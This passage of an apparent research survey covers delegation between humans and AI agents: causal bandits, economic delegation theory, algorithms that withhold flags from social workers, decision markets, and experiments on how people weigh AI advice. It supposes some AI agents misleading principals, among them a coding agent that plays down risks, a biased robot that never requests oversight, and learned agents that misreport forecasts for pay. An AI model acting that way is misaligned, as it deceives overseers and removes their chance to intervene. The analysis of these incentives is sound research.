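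However, the agent should sometimes intervene in the last step. In a version of the example from the same work, the reward is changed so that a high dose is always better. The best policy is then to fix the dose directly, even though the causal links are the same. Someone who knows only which factors influence which therefore can't tell who should make the last decision.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) widens the set of actions further by letting an agent set one part of a system to the value it would have had under different circumstances. In a hospital, an agent might order the dose that the doctor would have chosen if she hadn't known the patient's income. The hospital could learn that dose by asking the doctor to choose before it shows her the income, much as the casino can ask gamblers for their choice before it sends them to a machine.

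### How much an intention reveals

The number of available actions limits how much information an intended action can carry, but sometimes that is enough. In the original file deletion game, the human's intended answer reveals which version she has, because she would stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 2.0. An agent that hears her answer before it decides can run the code exactly when it is compatible, which raises the value from 1.75 to 2.

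In the variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, she would stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on the other two. The agent can't tell 1.1 from 2.0 by her intention, so it can't avoid the loss of 2 from running type A code on 1.1 without giving up the gain of 3 on 2.0. The pair earns 4/3, which is no better than the best joint rule without her intention. If she told the agent the version number, they would earn 5/3.

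Asking her for the fact itself is therefore better when she can say what she knows. Her intended action is most useful when she can't put the fact into words, as in the casino, or isn't allowed to share it, as with the patient's mood. But an agent that infers the mood from her choice may defeat the purpose of the privacy rule.

### People who know they will be overruled

In the simulations, intentions always come from the same fixed rule, but a real gambler who keeps asking for M1 and being sent to M2 may stop cooperating. This could happen even if she and the agent have the same goals, because she may believe her own choice was right.

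Suppose an agent has learned from honest answers and now always does the opposite of what people say. If a share $\lambda$ of gamblers name the machine they don't want in order to get the one they do, the average chance of winning is

$$0.45\,(1-\lambda) + 0.15\,\lambda = 0.45 - 0.30\,\lambda.$$

Once more than half of them do this, the agent would do better to ignore what they say. Gamblers who lose interest and answer at random lower the average less. If a share $\rho$ of gamblers do so, the average is $0.45 - 0.15\rho$, which never falls below the 0.30 from random play.

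If everyone misreported consistently, an agent that kept learning could recover, because a consistent lie is as informative as the truth. It would learn to start giving people the machine they name. But then they would no longer have a reason to lie, and if they went back to answering honestly, the agent would be wrong again. If people adapt faster than the agent does, it might never catch up.

A gambler has an incentive to lie only once the agent uses her answers. While the agent is still choosing actions at random, her answer doesn't affect which machine she gets. The learning phase is therefore a good time to collect honest intentions, but data from it can be a poor guide to how people behave afterwards.

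The link between intention and reward can change even if everyone stays honest. A hospital might train its physicians to take mood into account properly, so that their choices become good. An agent that had learned to reverse those choices would then do harm. Old records make learning faster, but they can also lead the agent to rely on a link that no longer exists, so it has to keep trying the human's intended action from time to time.

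As of early October 2026, no published work seems to extend these models to cases where people misreport their intentions or change them in response to the agent. The evidence for the existing models comes from simulations with invented payoffs. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* argues that the casino example is far from contrived because people are often unaware of what drives their decisions. The psychological research it cites makes hidden influences plausible, but an agent can exploit them only if they are also stable and affect which action is best.

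## When the two parties want different things

A gambler who lies about which machine she wants still shares the agent's goal, because both want her to win. A party with a different goal has a more lasting reason to mislead. A coding agent trained to finish tasks might play down the risk of a change, and a social worker who finds investigations burdensome might close cases his department would want him to pursue. When goals differ, who should decide depends on what each party would choose as well as what it knows.

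### The decision, a restricted choice or only a voice

Economists study this problem in the theory of delegation. A principal has the right to decide, but another party is better informed and has somewhat different preferences. The principal can hand over the decision, let the informed party choose within limits, or keep the decision and ask for advice. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* covers the second option, in which the principal fixes the permitted actions in advance. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that advice is more informative when the adviser's preferences are closer to the principal's. Dessein (2002) found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that the principal should hand over the decision rather than ask for advice, unless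 the conflict is large relative to her own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

For example, suppose a human has to decide how much computing time to give a job, from 0 to 1. An agent knows the right amount, but she considers every amount equally likely to be right. Her loss is the squared difference between the chosen and right amounts. The agent always wants to exceed the right amount by a fixed margin, called its bias. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives formulas for her average loss under each arrangement.

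| | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| She decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The agent advises and she decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The agent decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The agent decides, up to a fixed limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With a bias of 0.1, the agent can't credibly name the exact amount, because if she believed the agent, it would add 0.1. The most informative advice she can trust has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and she responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right amount is exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses. If the right amount is lower, the agent prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65, so the agent has no reason to lie. But the two messages leave out most of what the agent knows. If she lets the agent decide, she loses only $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

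With a bias of 0.3, no message is credible. Even if the agent could say only "almost nothing" or "more", the human would respond with about 0 or about 0.5. The agent always wants at least 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0, so it would always say "more". Letting the agent decide is now slightly worse than ignoring it.

The limit is best in both columns. For a bias of 0.3, the best limit is 0.7, so the agent gets what it wants if the right amount is at most 0.4 and gets 0.7 otherwise. However, she must be able to commit to this rule. If the agent chooses 0.5, she can work out that the right amount is 0.2 and will want to switch to that. An agent that expected this would choose differently, and its choice would only be advice.

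Advice also carries a risk of miscoordination. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains that advice always has an equilibrium in which the principal ignores it and so the adviser has no reason to make it informative, whereas delegation has only one equilibrium. The warehouse had a similar bad equilibrium, "never ask, always trust", even though both parties wanted the same thing.

### An algorithm's designer and a biased social worker

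A principal can also influence a biased party by controlling what it learns. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) points out that giving the party more information involves the same trade-off as giving it more choice, since both allow better use of information but weaken the principal's control. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, combines the two methods. In that paper, "the agent" is the economists' term for the informed party, here the human decision-maker, and the principal is the designer of a prediction algorithm.

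Xu's motivating example is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. Reports with high enough scores go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest. Xu supposes that he investigates too rarely, because investigations are costly to him, but knows things that the algorithm doesn't. The model has four steps:

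1. The designer chooses how the algorithm's prediction will depend on the truth, up to some maximum accuracy, and commits to that choice.
2. The algorithm produces its prediction, which both parties see.
3. The designer either acts on the prediction or delegates the decision.
4. If she delegates, the human decision-maker combines the prediction with his private evidence and acts.

Suppose half of all reports concern a child in danger. The designer wants as many correct decisions as possible, so she would investigate whenever the probability of danger is above 0.5. The social worker investigates only if the probability is at least 0.7. His private evidence is either alarming or reassuring, and it is right 80 per cent of the time.

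| Probability of danger given the prediction | His belief if his evidence is reassuring | His belief if it is alarming | Correct decisions if she acts | Correct decisions if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 90% | 80% |

Xu proves that the designer strictly gains from delegating if and only if one of the decision-maker's two possible beliefs is below both thresholds and the other is above both. This means that his evidence can change his decision, and that she agrees with his decision in either case. Only the middle row meets this condition. In the top row, he never investigates, although she would want him to if she saw alarming evidence. In the bottom row, he drops a case on reassuring evidence, although she would still investigate at a belief of 0.69, so delegating is worse than acting on the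 prediction.

A better informed human can therefore do more harm. If his evidence were right only 70 per cent of the time, he would trust it less and investigate every case in the bottom row, and 90 per cent of his decisions would be correct. When his evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, the share of correct decisions falls to 80 per cent. Xu shows that his having better evidence can hurt the designer only if she has to delegate. If she can choose after seeing the prediction, she can always act on it herself.

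### Why the best algorithm may hide something

Suppose the most accurate algorithm available flags a third of reports. Of the flagged reports, 90 per cent concern a child in danger, compared with 30 per cent of the others. These two groups are the bottom and top rows of the table, where his evidence is of no use to the designer.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The social worker decides without an algorithm | 80.0% |
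| The designer acts on the most accurate algorithm | 76.7% |
| The social worker always decides, with the most accurate algorithm | 73.3% |
| The designer acts on flagged reports and he decides the rest, with the best algorithm for this purpose | 82.5% |

The social worker makes worse decisions with the most accurate algorithm than with no algorithm. When a report has no flag, he is so reassured that he ignores his own alarming evidence.

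The designer gets the best algorithm in this example by suppressing about a quarter of the flags at random. A report without a flag then has a 37 per cent chance of concerning a child in danger. If the social worker's own evidence is alarming, the chance rises to exactly 70 per cent, just enough for him to investigate. (Xu assumes that he does what the designer prefers when he is indifferent, and suppressing slightly more flags would have the same effect.) He now uses his evidence on every unflagged report, and the remaining flags are as reliable as before. Judged alone, this algorithm would look worse, because it misses 55 per cent of the children in danger instead of 40 per cent, and acting on it without him would give only 70 per cent correct decisions.

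Xu proves that when the most accurate algorithm isn't best, the best one is usually as informative as possible in one direction and withholds just enough information in the other to keep the human decision-maker willing to take the action the designer prefers. If the algorithm were right 85 per cent of the time for both kinds of report, it would be best to hide nothing, because the two parties tend to agree when a prediction is confident. The most accurate algorithm would also be best if the social worker shared the designer's threshold, and 83.3 per cent of decisions would then be correct.

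On these numbers, lowering the social worker's threshold seems better than hiding flags. If the department could lower it from 0.70 to 0.63, perhaps by giving him more time for each case, he would act on alarming evidence even when the most accurate algorithm had raised no flag. The pair would then reach 83.3 per cent without hiding any warnings about children in danger. Hiding flags also works only if the designer knows the social worker's threshold and the quality of his evidence, and if the social worker updates his beliefs correctly. Xu acknowledges that people might detect an algorithm that hides flags and stop trusting it.

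Xu suggests that such conflicts may explain why people with algorithmic help often do worse than the algorithm alone. But people can also misread a prediction when there is no conflict of goals, and Xu leaves distinguishing the two causes in data to future work. Xu also treats Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, as a rule that a human must always decide. That is a strong reading, since a person can oversee a system without making every decision.

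Jain and Roy find that revealing information can change what an adviser is willing to say, which is another reason to withhold it. In their example, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. She wants more than headquarters does, especially if demand will be strong, so a public forecast of strong demand can make her advice worthless. A fully revealing forecast lets her communicate five distinctions about local conditions if demand will be weak and none if it will be strong. The best forecast is vaguer and allows four or two, depending on what it predicts. In Jain and Roy's calculations, such forecasts reduce the loss by up to about 10 per cent. If headquarters can instead commit to a limit on the manager's choice, no forecast is needed, and the loss in this example is about 72 per cent lower than with the best forecast.

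### Paying agents for honest forecasts

A principal who can pay her advisers can also use a decision market. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) considers several artificial agents, each with a private signal and an interest only in its own payment. In every round, the principal chooses one of two urns and wants to choose a red urn. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one third in a blue urn. Each agent secretly draws a ball from one urn. The agents then take turns reporting the probability that each urn is red, and each may revise the previous agent's report.

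The principal pays each agent for how much it improved on the previous report. The difficulty is that she finds out the colour only of the urn she chooses. Let $\phi$ be the probability with which she chose that urn, and let $p$ and $p'$ be its probability of being red before and after the agent's revision. The agent receives

$$\frac{1}{\phi} \ln \frac{p'}{p} \;\text{ if the urn is red}, \qquad \frac{1}{\phi} \ln \frac{1-p'}{1-p} \;\text{ if it is blue}.$$

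The logarithm makes an agent's expected payment highest when it reports what it believes. Dividing by $\phi$ corrects for how likely each urn is to be chosen, as in EXP4. If the principal chooses an urn one time in ten, she pays ten times as much for a report about it, so the agent's expected payment doesn't depend on which urn she is likely to choose. This works only if every urn has some chance of being chosen. Wang and Pfeiffer's principal chooses the urn with the higher reported probability 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent.

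To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose the current report is 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.7 for urn 2. The next agent has drawn a red ball from urn 1, so it should raise the report for urn 1 to 0.67 and leave the one for urn 2 at 0.7. It could also lie and lower the report for urn 2 to 0.6. Its expected payments are as follows.

| | She always chooses the urn with the higher report | She does so 90 per cent of the time |
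|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | 0.057 |
| Urn 2 lowered to 0.6 | 0.057 | 0.035 |

If the human always chooses the urn with the higher report, an honest agent earns nothing, because she chooses urn 2 and the agent has told her nothing new about it. The agent can earn a payment by reporting a falsely low value for urn 2 so that she chooses urn 1, but this lowers her chance of getting red from 0.70 to 0.67. If she sometimes chooses the urn with the lower report, the lie costs the agent more than a third of its payment.

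The agents in the simulations had to learn how to report from the payments alone. When 3, 5, 9 or 15 signals were divided among the same number of agents, the final reports came close to the correct probabilities, and the principal earned about as much as with a single agent that saw every signal. The single agent needed more training as the number of signals grew, but the separate agents did not. In both cases the principal earned less than the ideal because she deliberately chose the less promising urn in a tenth of the rounds.

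Wang and Pfeiffer also tested a principal who always chooses the urn with the higher report. A single agent usually learned to report honestly even though lying would have paid more, but in some runs it learned to understate one urn's chances. With three agents, the first exaggerated the chances of both urns and received most of the money. The other two corrected it, so the final reports were still fairly accurate. These results are weak evidence that the simpler rule is safe, because the agents learned by small adjustments, and a small lie that doesn't change the principal's choice only reduces the payment. Agents that can plan might more easily find a larger lie that pays.

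The payment rule also assumes that the agents don't care which urn the principal chooses. In the example, an agent could lower its report for urn 2 to just under 0.67 and lose about 0.0025 in payment on average. This would raise the chance that she chooses urn 1 from 10 to 90 per cent. An agent would do better to lie if it gained more than about 0.003 from her choosing urn 1, which is roughly 6 per cent of the payment it expects for an honest report. An advertising company that recommends its own product probably gains much more, so the principal would have to pay a great deal for honest reports.

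### Which results survive a conflict of goals

In Tong's warehouse, the robot's requests for oversight are credible because it has no motive to lie. To see how much conflict the arrangement can tolerate, suppose the robot receives a private bonus $g$ for each retrieval that goes ahead, on top of the shared reward, perhaps because its developer trained it to move as many loads as possible. When it finds a hazard, asking gains it 320 in shared reward but carries an even chance of losing the bonus, so it still asks as long as $g$ is below 640. If the bonus were for avoiding work instead, the robot would start to ask about safe retrievals once the bonus exceeded 630.

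The robot's request can thus stay credible despite a moderate conflict if the robot also cares enough about the shared reward. But a robot with a bonus above 640 never asks, and the operator can intervene only if it does. She can't distinguish this robot from an honest one in a safe warehouse by its silence alone, so she has to know something about the robot's goals before its silence can reassure her.

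Recommendations are similarly robust when there are few options. In *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014), a principal with no information of her own must accept or reject a project. If the adviser's bias is small, she follows the advice, and the result is the same as under delegation. *Optimally Biased Expertise* explains that when the choice is a quantity, such as computing time, any bias makes her want to adjust the recommendation. A biased agent's advice on whether to treat a patient may therefore be trustworthy even if its advice on the exact dose isn't. Under a shared reward, any code both parties understood would work, but now the agent must also want to report truthfully in it.

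Several other results fail when the parties' preferences differ. The best joint rule is no longer self-enforcing, because a party may gain by deviating from it. More information can reduce the payoff even if everyone understands everyone else's rule, as the social worker's example shows. In the file deletion game, it hardly mattered who decided once either party could report everything it knew, but a biased party won't report everything. *Delegation in Teams* (Arve and Honryo, 2025) shows that the choice of decision-maker also affects how much the others reveal. They tell more to a decision-maker whose preferences are close to theirs, but this benefit has to be weighed against the decision-maker's own bias.

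Garber and colleagues' result about redundant information only partly holds when the two parties want different things. A principal can still ignore a party that has nothing to add to what she knows, but she can't always leave the decision to a party that knows everything she does. The agent with a bias of 0.3 knows more than the human about the right amount of computing time, yet she still does better by ignoring it than by letting it choose freely.

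Methods that choose between the parties based on their results depend less on their motives. If a social worker's reluctance to investigate raises his error rate on some cases, a deferral algorithm sends those cases elsewhere without having to identify the reason. This works if the reward measures what the designer wants and the social worker doesn't change his behaviour in response. If he wants fewer cases, he can perform badly on the kinds he dislikes, and the algorithm will learn to stop sending them to him.

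## Experiments with people who know something the agent does not

In most of these models, the human follows a rule the modeller chose. She draws either every valid conclusion from what the agent tells her or none, and she knows when her own information matters. In the repeated games, she also learns from outcomes at a calculable rate. Experiments with people can test each of these assumptions.

Two research groups have also combined a bandit algorithm with real people's decisions. In both systems, a person makes the final choice. The bandit limits her options in one system and chooses what help she sees in the other.

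| | Context | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the choice | None | How many options to leave open | Minus the number of forest tiles that catch fire in one game |
| Modiste | The image or question | Which form of help to show | 0 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one |

The other studies contain no such algorithm. They show how people use advice and private information, but they don't test a bandit model.

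### A bandit that sets how much choice people have

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play ten games each in which they fought a wildfire on a ten-by-ten grid. In each turn, burning tiles can set fire to their healthy neighbours, and the player puts out one burning tile. An agent trained on the same game narrows the player's choice in four steps:

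1. The agent scores every available tile, and the system rescales the scores so that the best tile has a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0.
2. The system adds a small random boost to every score except the best.
3. It offers the player the best tile and any other tile whose boosted score is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
4. The player chooses one of the tiles on offer.

The player can choose freely if $\varepsilon$ is 1 and can do little except follow the agent if it is 0. The bandit searches for the value in between that gives the best results. Each of its rounds is a whole game, because every new game starts afresh. A single turn wouldn't fit the bandit model because it affects how the fire spreads afterwards.

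The random boost makes the average reward change smoothly with $\varepsilon$, so results at one value are also evidence about nearby values. The algorithm can start with a few wide ranges of $\varepsilon$ and test the midpoint of each. It drops the ranges that do clearly worse than the best one, splits the rest in half and tests the new ranges over more games.

With the best $\varepsilon$, around 0.1, players earned 29.65 per cent more reward than players with a free choice, and 2.31 per cent more than the agent playing alone. Since the reward counts lost tiles, these figures presumably mean that the fire burned that much less of the forest. The agent alone would then have lost about 28 per cent fewer tiles than players with a free choice, so nearly all of the improvement came from the agent. Straitouri and colleagues picked the best of about 40 values after seeing the results, so luck may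 explain part of the 2.31 per cent, although several other values also beat the agent.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the bandit on the recorded games rather than live. It found good values of $\varepsilon$ faster than a method that divided the games evenly among 100 values. One of the runs they show used 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played, so it must have drawn some results more than once. They also prove a guarantee for the algorithm, but at the setting they used, their bound on the probability that the guarantee fails is greater than 1, so only the simulation gives evidence that the algorithm works there.

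The study also provides little evidence about private information, because the players and the agent saw the same grid. The model allows for a human who sees more than the agent, such as a doctor who has talked to the patient. Whether narrowing the choices helps such a person depends on which action her information favours. Suppose the agent scores three sites at 1, 0.95 and 0, and the system offers every site within 0.1 of the best. A fire commander who hears that the road to the first site is blocked can switch to the second, but if she hears that people are trapped at the third, she can't send anyone there because the system doesn't offer it.

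So narrowing doesn't require people to know when to trust the agent, but it assumes they rarely have good reasons to choose something the agent rates low. The agent was a small neural network trained with a method from 2015. A stronger agent might leave players less to add in this game, and the best $\varepsilon$ would then be closer to 0.

### A bandit that learns what help each person needs

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2025), Bhatt, Chen and colleagues ran a bandit live. Their system, Modiste, starts with no information about a person and learns which form of help makes her most accurate on each kind of question. Her skills are a private type in the sense of Tong's oversight game, and Modiste must infer them from her answers. In each round, it picks the form of help with the best plausible result for the current question, she answers, and it records whether she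 was right. It gets no data on how she would have answered with different help.

Bhatt and colleagues tested two versions. One assumes that a person's error rate is a linear function of the question's features, and the other estimates it from that person's results on the most similar earlier questions.

In one experiment, 30 people each classified 100 images of animals. For each image, they worked alone, saw a model's prediction, or saw the distribution of several annotators' answers. Bhatt and colleagues corrupted some images so that each of these three options was best for different animals. They compared six arrangements with five people in each: the two versions of Modiste, each of the three options used for every image, and a fixed policy based on what had worked for most people in a pilot study. Over the last ten images, people using the similarity version of Modiste made fewer errors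 than those in any other arrangement ($p < 0.001$).

In the published text, Bhatt and colleagues give the sizes of such differences only for simulated participants, which they built from real people's answers in the pilot study. On the image task, simulated participants who were better with some animals than others had the following error rates, in percentage points above the lowest they could have reached.

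| Arrangement | Excess errors |
|---|---|
| No help | 50 |
| Always the model's prediction | 35 |
| Always the annotators' answers | 27 |
| Modiste, linear version | 19 |
| The majority policy | 15 |
| Modiste, similarity version | 8 |

In another experiment, 50 people each answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer. People made fewer errors with either version of Modiste than with no help ($p < 0.01$). Neither version did better on average than always showing the model's answer, because most people did better on every topic when they saw it. Modiste still learned to hide the answer on mathematics questions from some people who were good at mathematics.

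That result depends on an old language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 2022, which was good at three of the four topics but poor at elementary mathematics. Current models don't have that weakness, so repeating the experiment would probably show even less reason to hide the answer. The image experiment holds up better because the bandit had to find a pattern the researchers planted, which doesn't depend on how good the model was.

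Modiste could learn within 100 rounds because it had only 15 combinations of animal and form of help to learn about (five kinds of animal and three forms of help), which leaves about seven images for each. This fits Bordt and von Luxburg's argument for giving the agent a short list of policies.

The algorithms also assume that a person's error rate with each form of help stays the same. But Modiste showed participants after every answer whether they and the help had been right, so they could learn when to rely on it. If they did, their early answers did not predict their later ones well. This probably matters little over half an hour but could matter a lot over a year of use.

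### Knowing when private information matters

Neither system shows how well people use a fact about the current case that the agent doesn't have. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Jordan Tong (2026) tested this directly in an online experiment, reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. (Jordan Tong is not the author of the oversight game.) Participants predicted the demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's predictions and adjust or override them using information that the algorithm lacked.

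Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with about the same weight every time. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting. It leads people to follow the algorithm too closely when they have important information the algorithm lacks, and not closely enough when they don't.

For example, a shop manager might tend to guess demand 20 units too high. In festival weeks, she also knows that demand will be 60 units higher than usual, which the algorithm can't know.

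| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 100 | 160 |
| The algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Her own prediction | 120 | 180 |
| The average of the two | 110 | 140 |
| The algorithm's prediction plus the festival | 100 | 160 |

If she averages the two predictions, she is 10 units too high in the ordinary week and 20 too low in the festival week. A different constant weight doesn't solve the problem. If both kinds of week are equally common, the average squared error is smallest when she puts a weight of about 0.71 on her own prediction, which leaves her 14 units too high in the ordinary week and 4 too low in the festival week. If every policy on her list is a constant weight, she can settle on the best one and have no regret in the bandit sense, but still make avoidable errors every week.

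In the experiment, this habit increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and this reduced prediction error by 25 per cent. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, as in the last row of the table. This reduced error by 34 per cent.

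The success of the first remedy suggests that people are bad at this partly because they don't know what the agent has already taken into account. The manager can't tell whether to add 60 units for the festival unless she knows whether the algorithm left it out. In Bordt and von Luxburg's model, the human has to find this out by trial and error, but the manager can see it at once from a list of the algorithm's inputs.

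People need a similar kind of knowledge when they decide which cases to hand over. Fügener et al. (2019), in *Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, call the ability to assess one's own capabilities "metaknowledge" and argue that good delegation depends on it. In an invented example, a person classifies images, half of them easy and half hard. She is right about 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones, and an agent is right about 75 per cent of both. If she keeps the easy images and hands over the hard ones, 82.5 per cent of the answers are correct. But if she can tell easy images from hard ones only 60 per cent of the time, the share falls to 74.5 per cent, slightly below the 75 per cent the agent would get alone. She has to sort more than 62.5 per cent of the images correctly for her delegation to improve on the agent's result.

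Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how information about an AI's abilities and about the data changes what people delegate to the AI. An earlier version, *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024), explains that people might need this information because an AI learns from its training how the data are distributed, which people usually don't know. People, in turn, may have information about a case that the AI lacks. Spitzer and colleagues gave people some of the information available to the AI's side, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues studied what people do with facts the AI lacks.

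### How much weight people give to advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed cases using real medical information. They worked with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The radiologist always made the final assessment. On average, the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, but the clinical history did.

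So the radiologists' private information was useful, but they gained little by combining it with the AI's. The 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also ignored the correlation between the two, which arises because a radiologist and an AI looking at the same image notice many of the same things.

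These errors have different effects. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the scan, and what the radiologist sees raises that chance to 80%.

- **The AI disagrees and has new evidence.** Its independent evidence makes the disease nine times less likely relative to its absence. The correct odds are 4 to 9, or a probability of 31 per cent. If she gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, the odds are 4 to 3, and she believes there is a 57 per cent chance of disease.
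- **The AI agrees but has nothing new.** It also puts the odds at 4 to 1, based on the same shadow that she saw. The correct probability is still 80 per cent. If she treats the AI's view as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she arrives at odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

If she makes both errors when the AI agrees, they partly cancel. With half weight on the repeated evidence, her odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. Persuading her to trust the AI more would improve her judgement when the AI has new evidence and worsen it when the AI repeats hers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model with a related distinction, between how much the AI adds to what the human already knows and how well she combines the two. Good advice can still fail to help if she combines it badly with what she knows.

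Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. This supports using deferral algorithms. The experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, so the AI is older than current systems. A better AI would change which cases to assign to whom, and might provide more information that radiologists don't already have. It wouldn't necessarily make radiologists better at combining that information with their own.

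A later study of fact-checking reached a similar conclusion. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information than because they underestimated the AI's. The best policy lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and gives the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction, although showing them the prediction adds almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. In the wildfire game, combining the human and the agent also improved results only slightly over letting the agent play alone.

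Neither study rules out a benefit from combining information when the human knows something important about the case. As in the deferral example with clear scans, the AI may confidently decide cases itself where the patient's history would have changed the answer.

People also give too little weight to information from others. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon et al. (2026) had participants learn about an urn by drawing balls from it and by finding out what a partner had drawn. In an experiment with 292 adults, participants gave their partner's information 41 per cent less weight than their own, even when they sat next to the partner and watched the draws, so distrust can't explain much of the effect. In a simpler experiment with 4,489 participants, Conlon et al. also found the pattern among more educated people.

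The partners in these experiments were human, but if the same habit applies to AI, making an agent more transparent or trustworthy will solve only part of the problem. But the habit is much weaker than complete neglect. Tong's warehouse operator would have to overlook about 94 per cent of what a request implies before she let a hazardous retrieval go ahead. That is far more than the 41 per cent, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

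### Whether people learn over repeated rounds

There is less evidence on whether people learn about an agent the way the repeated games assume. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares how participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy with how they should have revised them, in tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images. Participants who thought the AI more likely to be right were substantially more willing to hand decisions to it ($p < 0.001$). General trust in automation also predicted delegation, but knowledge about AI did not.

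This supports one part of Tong's repeated game, in which the human's belief about the agent determines whether she trusts or oversees it. It doesn't show that people's beliefs were accurate, since people can act consistently on a wrong belief. The link between belief and delegation was weakest for questions about images, where participants already delegated a lot, so someone who delegates nearly everything may keep doing so for a while after she begins to doubt the agent.

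In *Trust in the machine* (Ferraz, Houf and colleagues, 2025), participants faced a bandit problem and could repeatedly delegate their choices to an algorithm. The treatments varied explanation, payment and automation, so the experiment is about people's willingness to delegate rather than how they use private information.

As of early October 2026, no published experiment seems to put people in the full repeated game, where each party has private information and the human has to work out what the agent's requests mean. Such an experiment would be feasible. In the earlier example with incident rates of 30 and 10 per cent, about five in six operators who update correctly would stop trusting the robot within twenty retrievals, just by watching the outcomes. Researchers could give one group a robot that asks about hazards and another group a robot that never asks, and measure how much sooner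 the first group starts to intervene. If they told only half of the first group the rule for when the robot asks, they could also measure how much of the benefit depends on knowing it in advance.
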